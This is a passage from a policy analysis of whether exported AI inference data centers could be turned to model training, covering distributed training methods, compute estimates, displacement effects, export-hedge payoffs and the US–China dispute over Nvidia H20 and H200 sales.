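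Covenant's organisers paid contributors through a blockchain. The run averaged 17 contributing groups, against a maximum of 20, and at least 70 participants helped at some point. Lidin and colleagues still had to lengthen part of the training schedule because of low participation. Repeating the run at Grok 4's scale in the same time would take roughly 140,000 B200s. Epoch AI concludes that internet-wide training is technically feasible at frontier scale but unlikely to gather enough chips this decade.

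Volunteer runs therefore provide little evidence about how many chips an exported site adds to a rival's total. They are more useful as a stress test of the software. A method that works with strangers joining and leaving over internet connections should also work between a few well-run data centers.

### Memory, reliability and speed

Sceptics point out that data parallelism requires each site to hold a complete copy of the model, along with its gradients and optimiser state. Together these commonly take 16 bytes per parameter, so a 100-billion-parameter model needs 1.6 terabytes, the memory of 20 H100s. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would need 134 H100s. The memory requirement rules out most volunteers, which is why Covenant's organisers expected each participant to have at least eight B200s. A site with 1,900 H100s has more than enough memory for either model.

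DiLoCo needs more memory than ordinary data parallelism because each site also keeps the shared starting weights and the outer momentum. Douillard and colleagues calculate the increase at 66%, counting only the weights and the optimizer's records. In the streaming version, a site can keep most of the extra data in its servers' ordinary memory, so memory use on the chips themselves rises by only about 2%.

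Volunteers with small chips can instead split the model between them. The startup Pluralis has trained models of about 8 billion parameters this way, compressing the intermediate results that pass between participants by up to 100 times. An exported data center wouldn't need to split a model with other sites unless the model was too large for a single site.

The reliability objection is stronger for DiLoCo's original form. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes the original's exchanges as still bandwidth-heavy and easily disrupted by slow participants and temporary failures. It proposes approximate averaging, part of which runs while the chips compute, and tests this on models of up to a billion parameters. Decoupled DiLoCo handles such disruptions by continuing without the missing sites. Splitting a run across sites can also make it more robust, because a broken chip then stops only one site.

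Speed is a more lasting constraint, mainly because of batch size rather than the links between sites. Adding sites usually increases the batch, which is the amount of text processed before each update. Beyond a certain size, the extra text improves the update little, so a developer can't make training arbitrarily fast by adding more sites. Charles and colleagues found that DiLoCo tolerates larger batches than ordinary training, which raises this limit but doesn't remove it. Four sites that replace one cluster of the same total size can keep the same overall batch, so they should rarely reach that limit.

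### Splitting a run to avoid oversight

Kryś and colleagues warn that low-communication training makes "compute structuring" easier. A developer splits a large run into smaller jobs at different cloud providers, so that no provider sees a job big enough to report. Even accurate reports from every provider could miss the run. Detecting the pattern would require providers to share information about which addresses their customers exchange data with and how much data the customers send.

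Network traffic may not reveal the training run. In the four-site example, sending 200 gigabytes every 500 steps would average 320 megabits a second from each site. The same 1,900 H100s, serving the same model at 10% of their 16-bit speed, would send out about 30 megabits of text a second, so the uncompressed exchange would stand out. Covenant's compression and 30-step interval would reduce the average to about 73 megabits a second. Using that compression with a 500-step interval would reduce it to about 4, although none of the runs in the table used both.

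Methods that recognise training from a site's power use and internal activity also work less well on split runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that software classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy where data center operators cooperated. Accuracy falls when developers spread the training across providers, and researchers haven't systematically tested the classifiers against people trying to fool them.

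Kryś and colleagues still expect export controls to be useful, because low-communication training doesn't reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. Four sites with 1,900 chips each count the same as one site with 7,600 under a limit on total exports, but not under a limit on the size of each site. Kryś and colleagues suggest that controls could also cover the links within servers and the speed of chips' memory. Limits on these links would affect multi-site training, since each site still depends on them, but would also make the largest models harder to serve. Limits on memory speed would probably slow text generation more than training, which makes them a poor fit for a policy meant to allow inference abroad.

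## How much training an exported inference data center could do

A site's latent training capacity is the amount of training it could do if its operator or tenant switched it from inference to training. It depends on the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that speed a training run reaches, and the length of the run.

### A site with 100,000 chips

An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. If 100,000 of them ran at 40% of that speed for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform

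100,000 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations.

Such a site would be large but not exceptional. Under the preliminary agreement with the United Arab Emirates, the state-backed company G42 would keep about 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips each year (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, 2025). OpenAI used far more at the end of 2025, the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s by the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

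The table compares four uses of the site with two training runs. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known run, according to Epoch AI. If frontier training compute kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4's release in July 2025, a frontier run in December 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations.

| Use of the site for 100 days | Share of peak speed | Operations | Compared with Grok 4 | Compared with 5 × 10²⁷ |
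|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all 100,000 chips | 40% | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 68% | 7% |
| Training on 20,000 chips | 40% | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 14% | 1.4% |
| Training on all chips with weak networking | 15% | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 26% | 2.6% |
| Generating rollouts only | 8% | 6.8 × 10²⁵ | 14% | 1.4% |

The whole site could match Grok 4's training compute in about five months but would need four years for the larger run. It could still train a model with more compute than many recent models used. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations and Claude Sonnet 4 took 5 × 10²⁵, though it labels both estimates speculative. It expects about 30 notable models to exceed 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027. A rival with only this site could train a model above that threshold, but probably not the largest one.

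*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes a range of 15–35% for pre-training on H800s, whose links are slower than the H100's. The weak-networking case uses the bottom of that range. A different method gives a similar answer. If the operator split the chips into 64 blocks of about 1,560 and used low-communication training between them, the site would do the equivalent of 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, assuming the efficiency loss that Epoch AI estimated for splitting a run.

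In the rollout case, the site never updates the model's weights. At the five-to-one ratio in RollArt's production run, it could supply rollouts to a learner of 20,000 H100s elsewhere, which would perform another 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That estimate depends heavily on the assumed utilization. Denain and Wu put utilization in reinforcement learning at 5–20% in their main text but 1–10% in their appendix, which gives a combined range of 8.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations. Newer hardware should do better, since capacity to run agents is growing faster than arithmetic capacity.

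All these figures scale with the size of the site. OpenAI had 1.74 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt site, the size of the first phase of the planned Emirati campus, would have about 920,000 H100-equivalents. It could perform 3.1 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, which would be a frontier training run or close to one.

### What a change of use requires

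The network is probably the hardest part to change. A serving site may have fast links only within each group of servers that holds a copy of the model, whereas training works best with fast links among all the chips. If the owner installed links among all the chips from the start, perhaps to attract a wider range of tenants, the site needs no new network. Otherwise the operator must buy and install network cards, switches and optical cable, or train less efficiently.

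Storage is a smaller obstacle. At four bytes a token, 15 trillion tokens of text take up 60 terabytes, which a link of 10 gigabits a second could bring in within 14 hours. Saving the state of the run, so that a failure doesn't wipe out days of work, is harder. For a model with a trillion parameters, each save can be up to 16 terabytes, an amount a serving site rarely writes at once, and finishing it in one minute requires a storage system that can write about 270 gigabytes a second.

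Training also makes the site's power use less steady than inference does. In a training run the chips all compute and then wait at the same time, whereas users' inference requests arrive independently. At OpenAI's ratio, 100,000 H100-equivalents would need about 110 megawatts. If their power use fell by half during each wait, the site's load would swing by 55 megawatts every few seconds, which could damage equipment or breach the terms of its grid connection. Operators can even out the load with batteries or by making the chips do useless calculations while they wait, but must first set this up and test it.

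The basic training software is free to download, but adapting it to a particular cluster and keeping the run going take skilled people. If each chip fails about once a year, as Douillard and colleagues assumed in their simulation of decoupled training, a site with 100,000 chips would have a failure about every five minutes. In ordinary training, one failure can stop the whole run, while at a serving site it stops only one copy of the model. Some failed chips need replacing, and a government that had seized the site might be unable to import spare parts.

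The user also needs a starting point. Pre-training from scratch requires trillions of tokens of cleaned text and a tested recipe. Starting from an open-weight model requires much less, because its weights take up only a few terabytes, as Patel and colleagues point out. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Further training of such a model could take little of the site's time. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was probably a little over 266,000 chip-hours, which 100,000 chips supply in under three hours. A real run would take longer because its steps must happen in order, but the site could conduct dozens of runs at once.

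How long it takes to convert a site to training depends mostly on who is converting it. A company that already trains models elsewhere and rents a site with fast network links throughout could plausibly start within a few weeks. If the site needs new network equipment, delivery and installation might add three to nine months. A host government that took over a site without its staff might need a year or fail altogether. These are rough engineering estimates. Producing rollouts needs almost no conversion, since the software is close to what the site already runs.

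### The cost of switching off the service

A 100-day run on 100,000 chips uses 240 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour, so the owner could have rented out the same capacity for $360 million to $720 million.

A developer that serves its own models gives up more, because its customers pay more than the compute would rent for. Drawing on Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company made $11.6 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $5.6 billion on compute, or $2.08 of revenue per dollar of compute. That figure fell to $1.72 in the third quarter, according to the research firm Sacra, which notes that the spending also covers compute not used for serving. If half the spending went to serving, each dollar of serving compute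 earned about $3.40 to $4.20.

At these ratios, a developer like Anthropic would lose about $0.6 billion to $3 billion in revenue by switching the site to training, and might lose some customers permanently. That is a strong commercial deterrent when the new model would be only slightly better, but it would hardly deter a government that thought its security depended on the result.

### How developers divide their compute

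Large developers already use the same kinds of chips for inference, experiments and final training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

Final training runs take up a small part of the research half. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research compute with the estimated cost of training the models they released about a quarter later. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of that spending at OpenAI, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax. MiniMax's share falls to about 12% without its video models. The rest of the spending went on experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the operations performed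 than of the spending.

If OpenAI's ratio also held in 2025, final training runs used about 5% of its compute, or some 84,000 H100-equivalents at the end of the year, which is fewer than the generic site has. Running for a year at 40% of peak speed, that hardware would perform about 10²⁷ operations, spread over several models. Even if OpenAI roughly triples its compute spending in 2026, as planned, 5 × 10²⁷ operations looks high for one run. The fully converted site might therefore do between 7% and a third of a current frontier run.

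A rival can't simply copy a frontier developer's final training run, because developers find the right recipe through experiments. Denain and Wu suggest that a follower could learn much of that recipe from published papers, rumors and the leaders' models, so they expected followers to spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits the prediction but Z.ai doesn't, so they call the evidence inconclusive.

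An exported site could also run research experiments, which are smaller than final training runs and don't need a single huge network. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The compute needed to develop the most demanding ones doubled each year. The compute used in frontier training runs grows about fivefold a year, so a site of fixed size should stay useful for research longer than for final runs.

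How much this helps depends on what the user already has. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 870,000 H100-equivalents for research. Another 100,000 would raise its rate of progress by about 5%. Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute from mid-2024 to mid-2025, enough to rent 8,000 to 16,000 chips for the year at Denain and Wu's prices. With the same staff and 100,000 more chips, its software would have improved 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast. The model may well be inaccurate for such a large increase, since the staff might run out of good ideas to test. But it shows why a site that would add little to an American laboratory's progress could greatly speed up a smaller developer's.

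Some inference is also research, because agents that write and run experiments need to generate text, which an exported site could do. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research compute during one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic proposes that the public should be able to track how laboratories allocate compute.

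### How readily operators move chips

Companies already move capacity between uses and users on a large scale. Anthropic has built software that assigns workloads to chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD across several clouds. Forlini reports that Anthropic told investors this took years of significant investment. A less experienced tenant therefore couldn't copy it quickly.

Whole sites can also switch to new users. SpaceX now rents data center capacity to Anthropic and Google, including at Colossus 1 in Memphis, which xAI built to train Grok. Either side can end the Colossus 1 contract on 90 days' notice, according to Your AI Reference (2026). *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) describes two SpaceX agreements worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and gives January 2027 as the earliest date for notice. Anthropic also bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute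 in the third quarter of 2026, about half of the total in Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. Tenants can evidently gain or lose very large amounts of capacity within months.

Sources agree less about whether companies shift compute between research and deployment from day to day. One view in ChinaTalk is that the two compete for compute inside the leading companies, which might run experiments at night when fewer people use their products. A reader objected that research teams at top laboratories receive fixed budgets in advance and queue enough experiments to keep their chips fully occupied. Both accounts could be right on different timescales. A fixed budget would prevent hourly switching, but OpenAI's change between 2024 and 2025 shows that companies reset the balance over longer periods.

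### Displacement

An exported site that only runs inference can still add to training, because a developer that moves some of its inference there can use more of its own chips for training. Leicht suggests this could happen in China, where H20s could free up smuggled training chips that currently have to run inference.

Suppose a developer has 100,000 general-purpose chips and, like OpenAI, wants to use half its capacity for research and half for serving. It then gains 40,000 chips that serve equally well but can't train. To split the new total of 140,000 evenly, it serves users with the 40,000 new chips and 30,000 of its old ones, and moves 20,000 old chips from serving to research. Its research capacity rises by 40%, as it would have if the new chips could train. The restriction starts to matter only when the developer has more than 100,000 inference chips, because by then all its old chips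 are already doing research.

An even split is also close to the theoretical optimum. Epoch AI calculates that if β orders of magnitude of extra training can replace α orders of magnitude of inference, a developer should spend α/(α + β) of its compute on training. At Ruiloba Portilla's exchange rate, training's share is 53%. The formula leaves out experiments, so the match with OpenAI's split is only approximate.

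Displacement can add more training capacity than conversion. Together, 50,000 H20s match the arithmetic speed of only 7,500 H100s, but when memory bandwidth is the bottleneck, they can generate as much text as nearly 60,000 H100s. By taking over inference from H100s, they could therefore free about eight times as much training capacity as they could provide themselves. The gain is smaller for services with long prompts or large batches, which the H20 handles less well. Still, making exported chips poor at training doesn't prevent their owner from training more.

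Unmet demand limits displacement. If customers are waiting for service, the developer may use all the new chips to serve them and free none of its other chips for training. This would often be the profitable choice, because demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply, according to *The Epoch Brief*. But a government could press the developer to favor training. Displacement also requires training chips outside the exported site, so a host country that has only that site couldn't use it this way.

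American companies benefit when they rent exported data centers, because a lab that serves its customers from the Gulf can use more of its chips in the United States for training. Five American companies already own 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, so they may well run much of the exported compute. Leicht also warns that each H20 sold to China could free a Huawei chip for export, which would then compete with American products.

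### When the export hedge fails

The table gives illustrative payoffs for the exporting country, compared with exporting nothing. Wider adoption is worth 4 points if progress is slow and 1 if it is fast. If a rival or a hostile host can train with the exported capacity, the exporter loses 1 point in the slow case and 10 in the fast one.

| Policy | Slow progress | Fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| No export | 0 | 0 |
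| Export, with no addition to others' training | +4 | +1 |
| Export, with others able to train | +3 | −9 |
| Export, with the exporter controlling the site | +4 | +2 |

If exported inference capacity can't be used for training, exporting is better than not exporting whether progress is slow or fast. If others can use it to train, exporting has a payoff of 3 if progress is slow and −9 if progress is fast, which is the case the policy was meant to insure against. The expected payoff is then 3(1 − p) − 9p, where p is the probability of fast progress, and it is positive only if p is below 25%.

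Different numbers would change the 25% figure, but exporting would work as a hedge only if the loss from fast progress were smaller than the benefit from adoption. Someone who thinks a rival with a frontier model does little harm can reasonably accept that trade. Someone confident that progress will be slow can too, but doesn't need a hedge.

Suppose instead that others gain from the capacity with probability c. The payoff in the fast case is then 1 − 10c, so the hedge is still worthwhile if c is below 10%. Several years in which every site served customers as promised could mislead an exporter into thinking c is low, because the incentive to convert sites to training changes with the pace of AI. Giving up as much as $3 billion in revenue for a slightly better model makes little sense, but a government might accept that loss if it expected a few months' lead to decide a strategic contest.

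Keeping sites small reduces the risk if harm jumps once a site can do a large enough share of a frontier training run. A site that can do 1% of a run probably won't create a new frontier developer, while one that can do 60% might. If harm instead rose in proportion to the number of chips, smaller exports would bring less harm but also fewer customers, so the trade-off would be no better. Keeping sites small should barely reduce service quality, since inference is easy to spread across sites. But an operator can use several small sites together for training, so the limit has to cover all the capacity it controls.

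A data center's small size also does more to protect the exporter's lead than to prevent someone from training a model with a particular dangerous ability. A site of fixed size matters less to that lead each year as frontier training runs grow, but it becomes more of a concern for the dangerous ability over time, because better methods reduce the compute needed to reach it.

If a site is slow to convert to training, the exporter has time to respond. If conversion took six months and the training run another 100 days, frontier training compute would grow about 3.5-fold over that period at its usual rate. The exporter could also use the delay to withhold spare parts or end contracts, provided it noticed the conversion. Slow conversion doesn't help against displacement or rollouts, because neither requires a new network.

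The effect of fungibility depends on who controls the site. If an American company runs it and decides who uses it, the United States can switch it to training when progress speeds up, so the payoff is higher in the last row than in the second. That higher payoff depends on keeping control in a crisis. If the host seizes the site with probability q, and the payoff then falls to −9, the expected payoff in the fast case is 2(1 − q) − 9q, so exporting is worthwhile only if q is below about 18%.

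## The dispute over selling inference chips to China

China has been the main test of whether a government can let a rival buy chips that are good for inference but poor for training. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, allowed them again a few months later, and in January 2026 made it possible to sell China a chip that is as good for training as the H100. Meanwhile, the Chinese government began to restrict imports of these chips.

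### How Nvidia redesigned its chips around the controls

The first controls, in October 2022, covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which kept the H100's arithmetic speed but had slower links. According to IFP, Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months before the October 2023 rules blocked it. Those rules dropped the condition about links and limited TPP and performance density. Nvidia then made the H20, which had slower arithmetic but restored the fast links. Neither set of rules limited a chip's memory bandwidth, and the H20 has more of it than the H100.

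The H800 sales had lasting effects because DeepSeek trained V3 on these chips. Some commentators cite DeepSeek's models as proof that export controls failed. ChinaTalk blames how the government set the first thresholds. It also estimates that controls take one to two years to have their full effect because companies stockpile chips beforehand and keep using them.

By early 2025, China had roughly a million H20s, and TikTok's owner ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered another 1.3 million for more than $16 billion. IFP urged the US government to block the order. Shortly afterwards, Nvidia disclosed that the US government had told it the exports violated a restriction on chips for Chinese supercomputers. That summer the Trump administration cleared the H20 for export again. The Chinese government then warned companies against using it and banned another Nvidia chip, the RTX Pro 6000D,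 according to Leicht. IFP later estimated that China would have about 1.46 million H20s installed by the end of 2025. The full order would have brought the total to about 2.3 million, so Nvidia probably delivered only part of it.

### The January 2026 rule

President Trump said after a 2025 summit with President Xi Jinping that approved Chinese customers could buy Nvidia's H200, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Until then, officials had reviewed licence applications for such chips with a presumption of denial. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

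| | H800 | H20 | H200 | Limit in the January 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 15,832 | 2,368 | 15,832 | 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.5 |
| Links to chips in the same server (gigabytes per second) | 400 | 900 | 900 | None |

During the H20 dispute, IFP recommended adding memory bandwidth to the controls. The new rule does this, but it sets the limit well above the H200's level. It allows nearly nine times the H20's TPP but only 1.6 times its memory bandwidth, so most of the increase is in arithmetic speed, which matters most for training. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H800, which the government blocked in 2023, along with faster links and 43% more memory bandwidth. The policy no longer depends on the exported chip being bad at training, though the H200 is further behind the best chips American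 developers have now than the H800 was in 2023.

The safeguards are now conditions of the sale. The exporter must certify that its sales to China won't delay American customers' orders or use manufacturing capacity needed for their chips. Shipments of a product to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized people from using the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export to confirm the chips' specifications.

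The exporter must still comply with separate restrictions on military and other prohibited uses, but none of the new conditions stops an approved company from training a model. The easier policy covers only exports from the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips to the United States first, where they face a 25% tariff.

### How many chips reached China

In July 2026, Jeffrey Kessler, a senior US commerce official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000, according to *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). By November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 each.

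The US government had approved far more sales, licensing ten companies for what was understood to be up to 100,000 chips each. But the companies had to keep most of that allowance outside mainland China, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong while the Chinese government withheld approval for large imports. The United States treats Hong Kong as part of China for export controls, so any chips stored there had already cleared US export controls.

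Nvidia's figures suggest that it had sold China far fewer than 600,000 chips. Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, said on November 17 that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, in the quarter ending October 25. For 600,000 chips, that would be $4,000 each, whereas an eight-chip H200 server cost roughly $900,000 in mainland China by the end of October and about a third of that a year earlier. If Nvidia charged $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would pay for about 80,000 chips. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the sale of chips in storage, or the two people who gave the figure of 600,000 may have overstated it. Kress also said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

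Even the confirmed deliveries are useful for training. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H200s would perform 3.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. That is about ten times the compute reportedly used to train Hunyuan-Large, but only 7% of the estimate for Grok 4. If the Hong Kong stockpile holds 600,000 chips, it could perform about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in the same time. The stockpile would have three times the arithmetic speed of the 1.3 million H20s that IFP wanted to stop, but only 55% of their memory bandwidth. This means the US government halted an order suited mainly to inference and then licensed chips much better suited to training.

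The Chinese government wanted the chips for training. AsiaOne cites a July report in The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total. For inference, officials wanted them to use Chinese processors first. China was trying to import training capacity and supply its own inference, whereas an export hedge assumes that a rival will import inference capacity and do without frontier training. In 100 days, 200,000 H200s could perform 6.8 × 10²⁶ operations, more than were used to train Grok 4.

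Chinese companies still wanted inference hardware from Nvidia. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than three million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, listed at over $35 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). The cards are less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export limits. According to Stan's *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026), Nvidia may fill only 5% to 10% of the orders, which would be roughly 150,000 to 300,000 cards.

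### The case for selling inference chips

Leicht reconstructs the case for H20 sales as resting on a bargain that both governments seemed to understand. The United States would keep China from building frontier AI, but would not try to stop China's economy from growing. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said in Beijing in 2024 that the controls covered only the most sensitive technology and weren't meant to hold China back. China then adapted by starting to build its own training chips instead of counting on American imports, and by planning to use AI throughout its economy. Those plans need few frontier training chips but a great deal of inference.

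The argument against banning H20 sales to China assumes that H20s alone can't produce a competitive frontier model. Nvidia designed and marketed the H20 for inference, so Chinese officials would see a ban as an attack on the use of AI. They might reasonably wonder whether the United States would next restrict the graphics cards used in manufacturing, access to American models, or electrical equipment.

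A government that felt its growth was under threat might take drastic action. Leicht suggests it could sabotage American AI projects, start a state-run development programme, tighten export controls on rare materials or older types of chip, or act earlier against Taiwan, but doesn't claim to know which of these would happen. The argument should appeal most to people who think the United States is already winning, because the side that is ahead has the most to lose from disruption. Leicht also values that companies had competed by selling AI at market prices, with relatively little military secrecy.

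Sales could also slow China's efforts to build its own AI hardware and software, because Chinese companies that could buy better chips from Nvidia would have less reason to adapt their software to Huawei's. Leicht expects Chinese chip production to grow whatever the United States does, so the decision whether to sell matters for only a few years. During those years, sales would give China more inference capacity but leave its chips and software less integrated. Leicht tends to think that this tradeoff, considered in isolation, would benefit the United States.

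This part of the case has become weaker. Leicht thought Chinese companies were making a mistake by relying on Nvidia and that their government was trying to correct it. By 2026 officials were steering inference towards Chinese processors, which gives developers a strong reason to improve the software for those chips. American sales can't do much to delay that work if the Chinese government keeps the chips out. The large graphics card orders suggest that companies would still choose Nvidia if they could, so sales might again delay the work if China relaxed its limits.

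Leicht's main reservation is that imported H20s would free Huawei chips for export. To compete with American suppliers abroad, China would have to offer its own chips, and it is unlikely to export many while Chinese companies are short of chips. Leicht considers this a serious objection even for people who accept the rest of the argument.

### The case against

IFP and ChinaTalk object that inference now helps developers improve models through synthetic data, reinforcement learning, and longer reasoning. ChinaTalk also cites automated AI research, in which agents propose and run experiments. More inference capacity lets more of these agents work at once, and each improvement they make could speed up the next.

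The technical point is correct. How much H20s would contribute depends on how much reinforcement learning a developer does, and reinforcement learning was still a fairly small part of DeepSeek's training in 2025.

IFP also made a legal argument. American rules forbid exporting these chips to China for a "supercomputer", and about 2,700 H20s in one data center would count as one. To stay below that limit, buyers of 1.3 million H20s would have to divide them among almost 500 sites. IFP thought this unlikely because AI data centers benefit from being large. It also pointed to clusters that Tencent and DeepSeek had probably already built in breach of the rule.

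The argument about the 500 sites is persuasive. Inference is easy to spread across many sites, but three companies would be unlikely to build hundreds of small data centers when they could build a few large ones. Nvidia's disclosure suggests that the government agreed with the legal conclusion, at least for a few months.

However, the supercomputer rule depends on a site's computing capacity, so even a cluster used only for inference could break it. The size of the order was therefore good evidence of a likely violation but weak evidence that the buyers planned to train models. An H200 has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed, so only about 400 would reach the rule's limit, and 10,000 would be enough for 25 such supercomputers. By licensing sales on that scale, the US government in practice gave up using cluster size to keep approved buyers from training.

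IFP also argued that the sales would leave American customers with fewer chips, because Nvidia could sell everything it made and each H20 used manufacturing capacity that could have gone to a better chip. To prevent this, the January 2026 rule requires exporters to certify that American customers won't have to wait.

Huawei couldn't have replaced Nvidia's chips in 2025 if sales had been banned, though a supporter of sales could argue that it would have. IFP put Huawei's 910C at about 60% of the H100's inference performance and the H20 at 120%, so each H20 could do the work of two 910Cs. The order was therefore equivalent to 2.6 million 910Cs, while Huawei had enough stockpiled parts to make about a million. According to ChinaTalk, it planned to produce 100,000 that year, along with 300,000 of the older 910B. Huawei now has newer chips, so these figures can't show what a ban would achieve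 in late 2026.

ChinaTalk argued that delaying a ban would be particularly dangerous because a rival could keep benefiting from exported inference chips for years after the ban began. A chip one generation old may still provide 60–70% of the latest generation's inference performance, while old chips quickly become uncompetitive for training. China also had many chips left over from a rush to build models in 2023. These were scattered in small clusters that were poorly suited to frontier training but could still serve models.

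Both observations also weaken the case for a ban. If older and scattered chips can run models well, China already has useful inference capacity, and H20s would add proportionally less to it. ChinaTalk acknowledges that restrictions on advanced chips won't stop that capacity from growing.

ChinaTalk's estimate of China's efficiency advantage is less convincing. It calculates that a country with one-fifteenth of the hardware and 30 times the efficiency could run twice as much inference. This relies on OpenAI's o1 costing about 27 times as much to run as DeepSeek's R1. That figure matches the ratio of the two companies' list prices, which include profit margins and so don't measure efficiency alone. DeepSeek also published many of its techniques, so American developers could use them too.

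### The total-compute view

The claim that H20s alone can't produce a frontier model has limited relevance to China, because it also has H800s, smuggled chips and Huawei's processors, which it could use for training while H20s handle inference. Some critics of the sales therefore take the total-compute view that export policy should limit a rival's whole stock of computing power, whatever it is used for.

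With a limit on total compute, officials don't have to predict how a buyer will use a particular chip or check whether that use later changes. The limit also covers chips that generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, chips that take over inference so that others can be used for training, and training split between several sites.

But officials still have to decide how to count chips with different strengths. If they set a limit equal to a given number of H100s, measuring chips by arithmetic speed would allow eight times as many H20s as measuring them by memory bandwidth. They could set a separate limit for each measure, but they would still have to decide how much training and how much text generation to allow.

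Leicht objects that a limit on total compute would look like a limit on economic growth. China might accept such a limit as a narrow technical measure if few people used AI. But American officials describe AI as a driver of future economic growth, and China plans to use it throughout its economy. Leicht allows that the limit might still be the right policy, but thinks its advocates understate how far it departs from the old policy.

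Supporters of the total-compute view can accept Leicht's objection and still defend their position. If displacement is large, the United States can't sell inference chips to China without also adding to China's training capacity. It must then accept either some help to Chinese frontier development or some harm to the wider Chinese economy. Leicht's objection identifies a drawback of the second choice, but it doesn't show that training and inference can be separated, as the original policy assumed.

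Critics of the sales also differ over how much they want to restrict. IFP mainly defends the older aim of keeping frontier capabilities out of China, and argues that this now requires controls on inference chips. ChinaTalk treats the spread of AI through the economy as a second area of competition, and wants controls to constrain China in both. Leicht's warning about economic containment therefore applies more directly to ChinaTalk's position than to IFP's.

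One possible compromise is to rent chips to Chinese companies without exporting them. Leicht likes the idea but doubts that it would reassure China, because a foreign government could cut off data centers that China's economy depended on. The American licensing rule of November 2026 for such rentals makes the offer even less attractive.

### Technical disagreements and disagreements about aims

Better measurements could settle several parts of the dispute. Developers could report how much of their training consists of generating rollouts, which would show how much inference chips contribute to training. Chinese companies' usage data would show how many of their H800s are running inference and could be moved to training if new inference chips arrived. Huawei's output determines how long a ban would leave China short of chips, and the quality of Huawei's software would show whether sales of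 Nvidia chips had delayed its development.

How the Chinese government would react to a ban is also a factual question, but hard to test. The H20 halt of 2025 lasted only a few months and took place during a wider trade dispute, so it provides little evidence about a lasting ban. China's later import limits suggest that it will accept some shortage of computing power to become less dependent on the United States, but it might not tolerate a larger shortage imposed from abroad.

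Other disagreements are about what the controls should achieve. Someone could accept all of IFP's technical points and still favour H20 sales because they think a confrontation is more dangerous than a smaller American lead. Someone could also agree with Leicht that H20s add little to frontier training but oppose the sales because they want to slow China's use of AI in its economy or armed forces.

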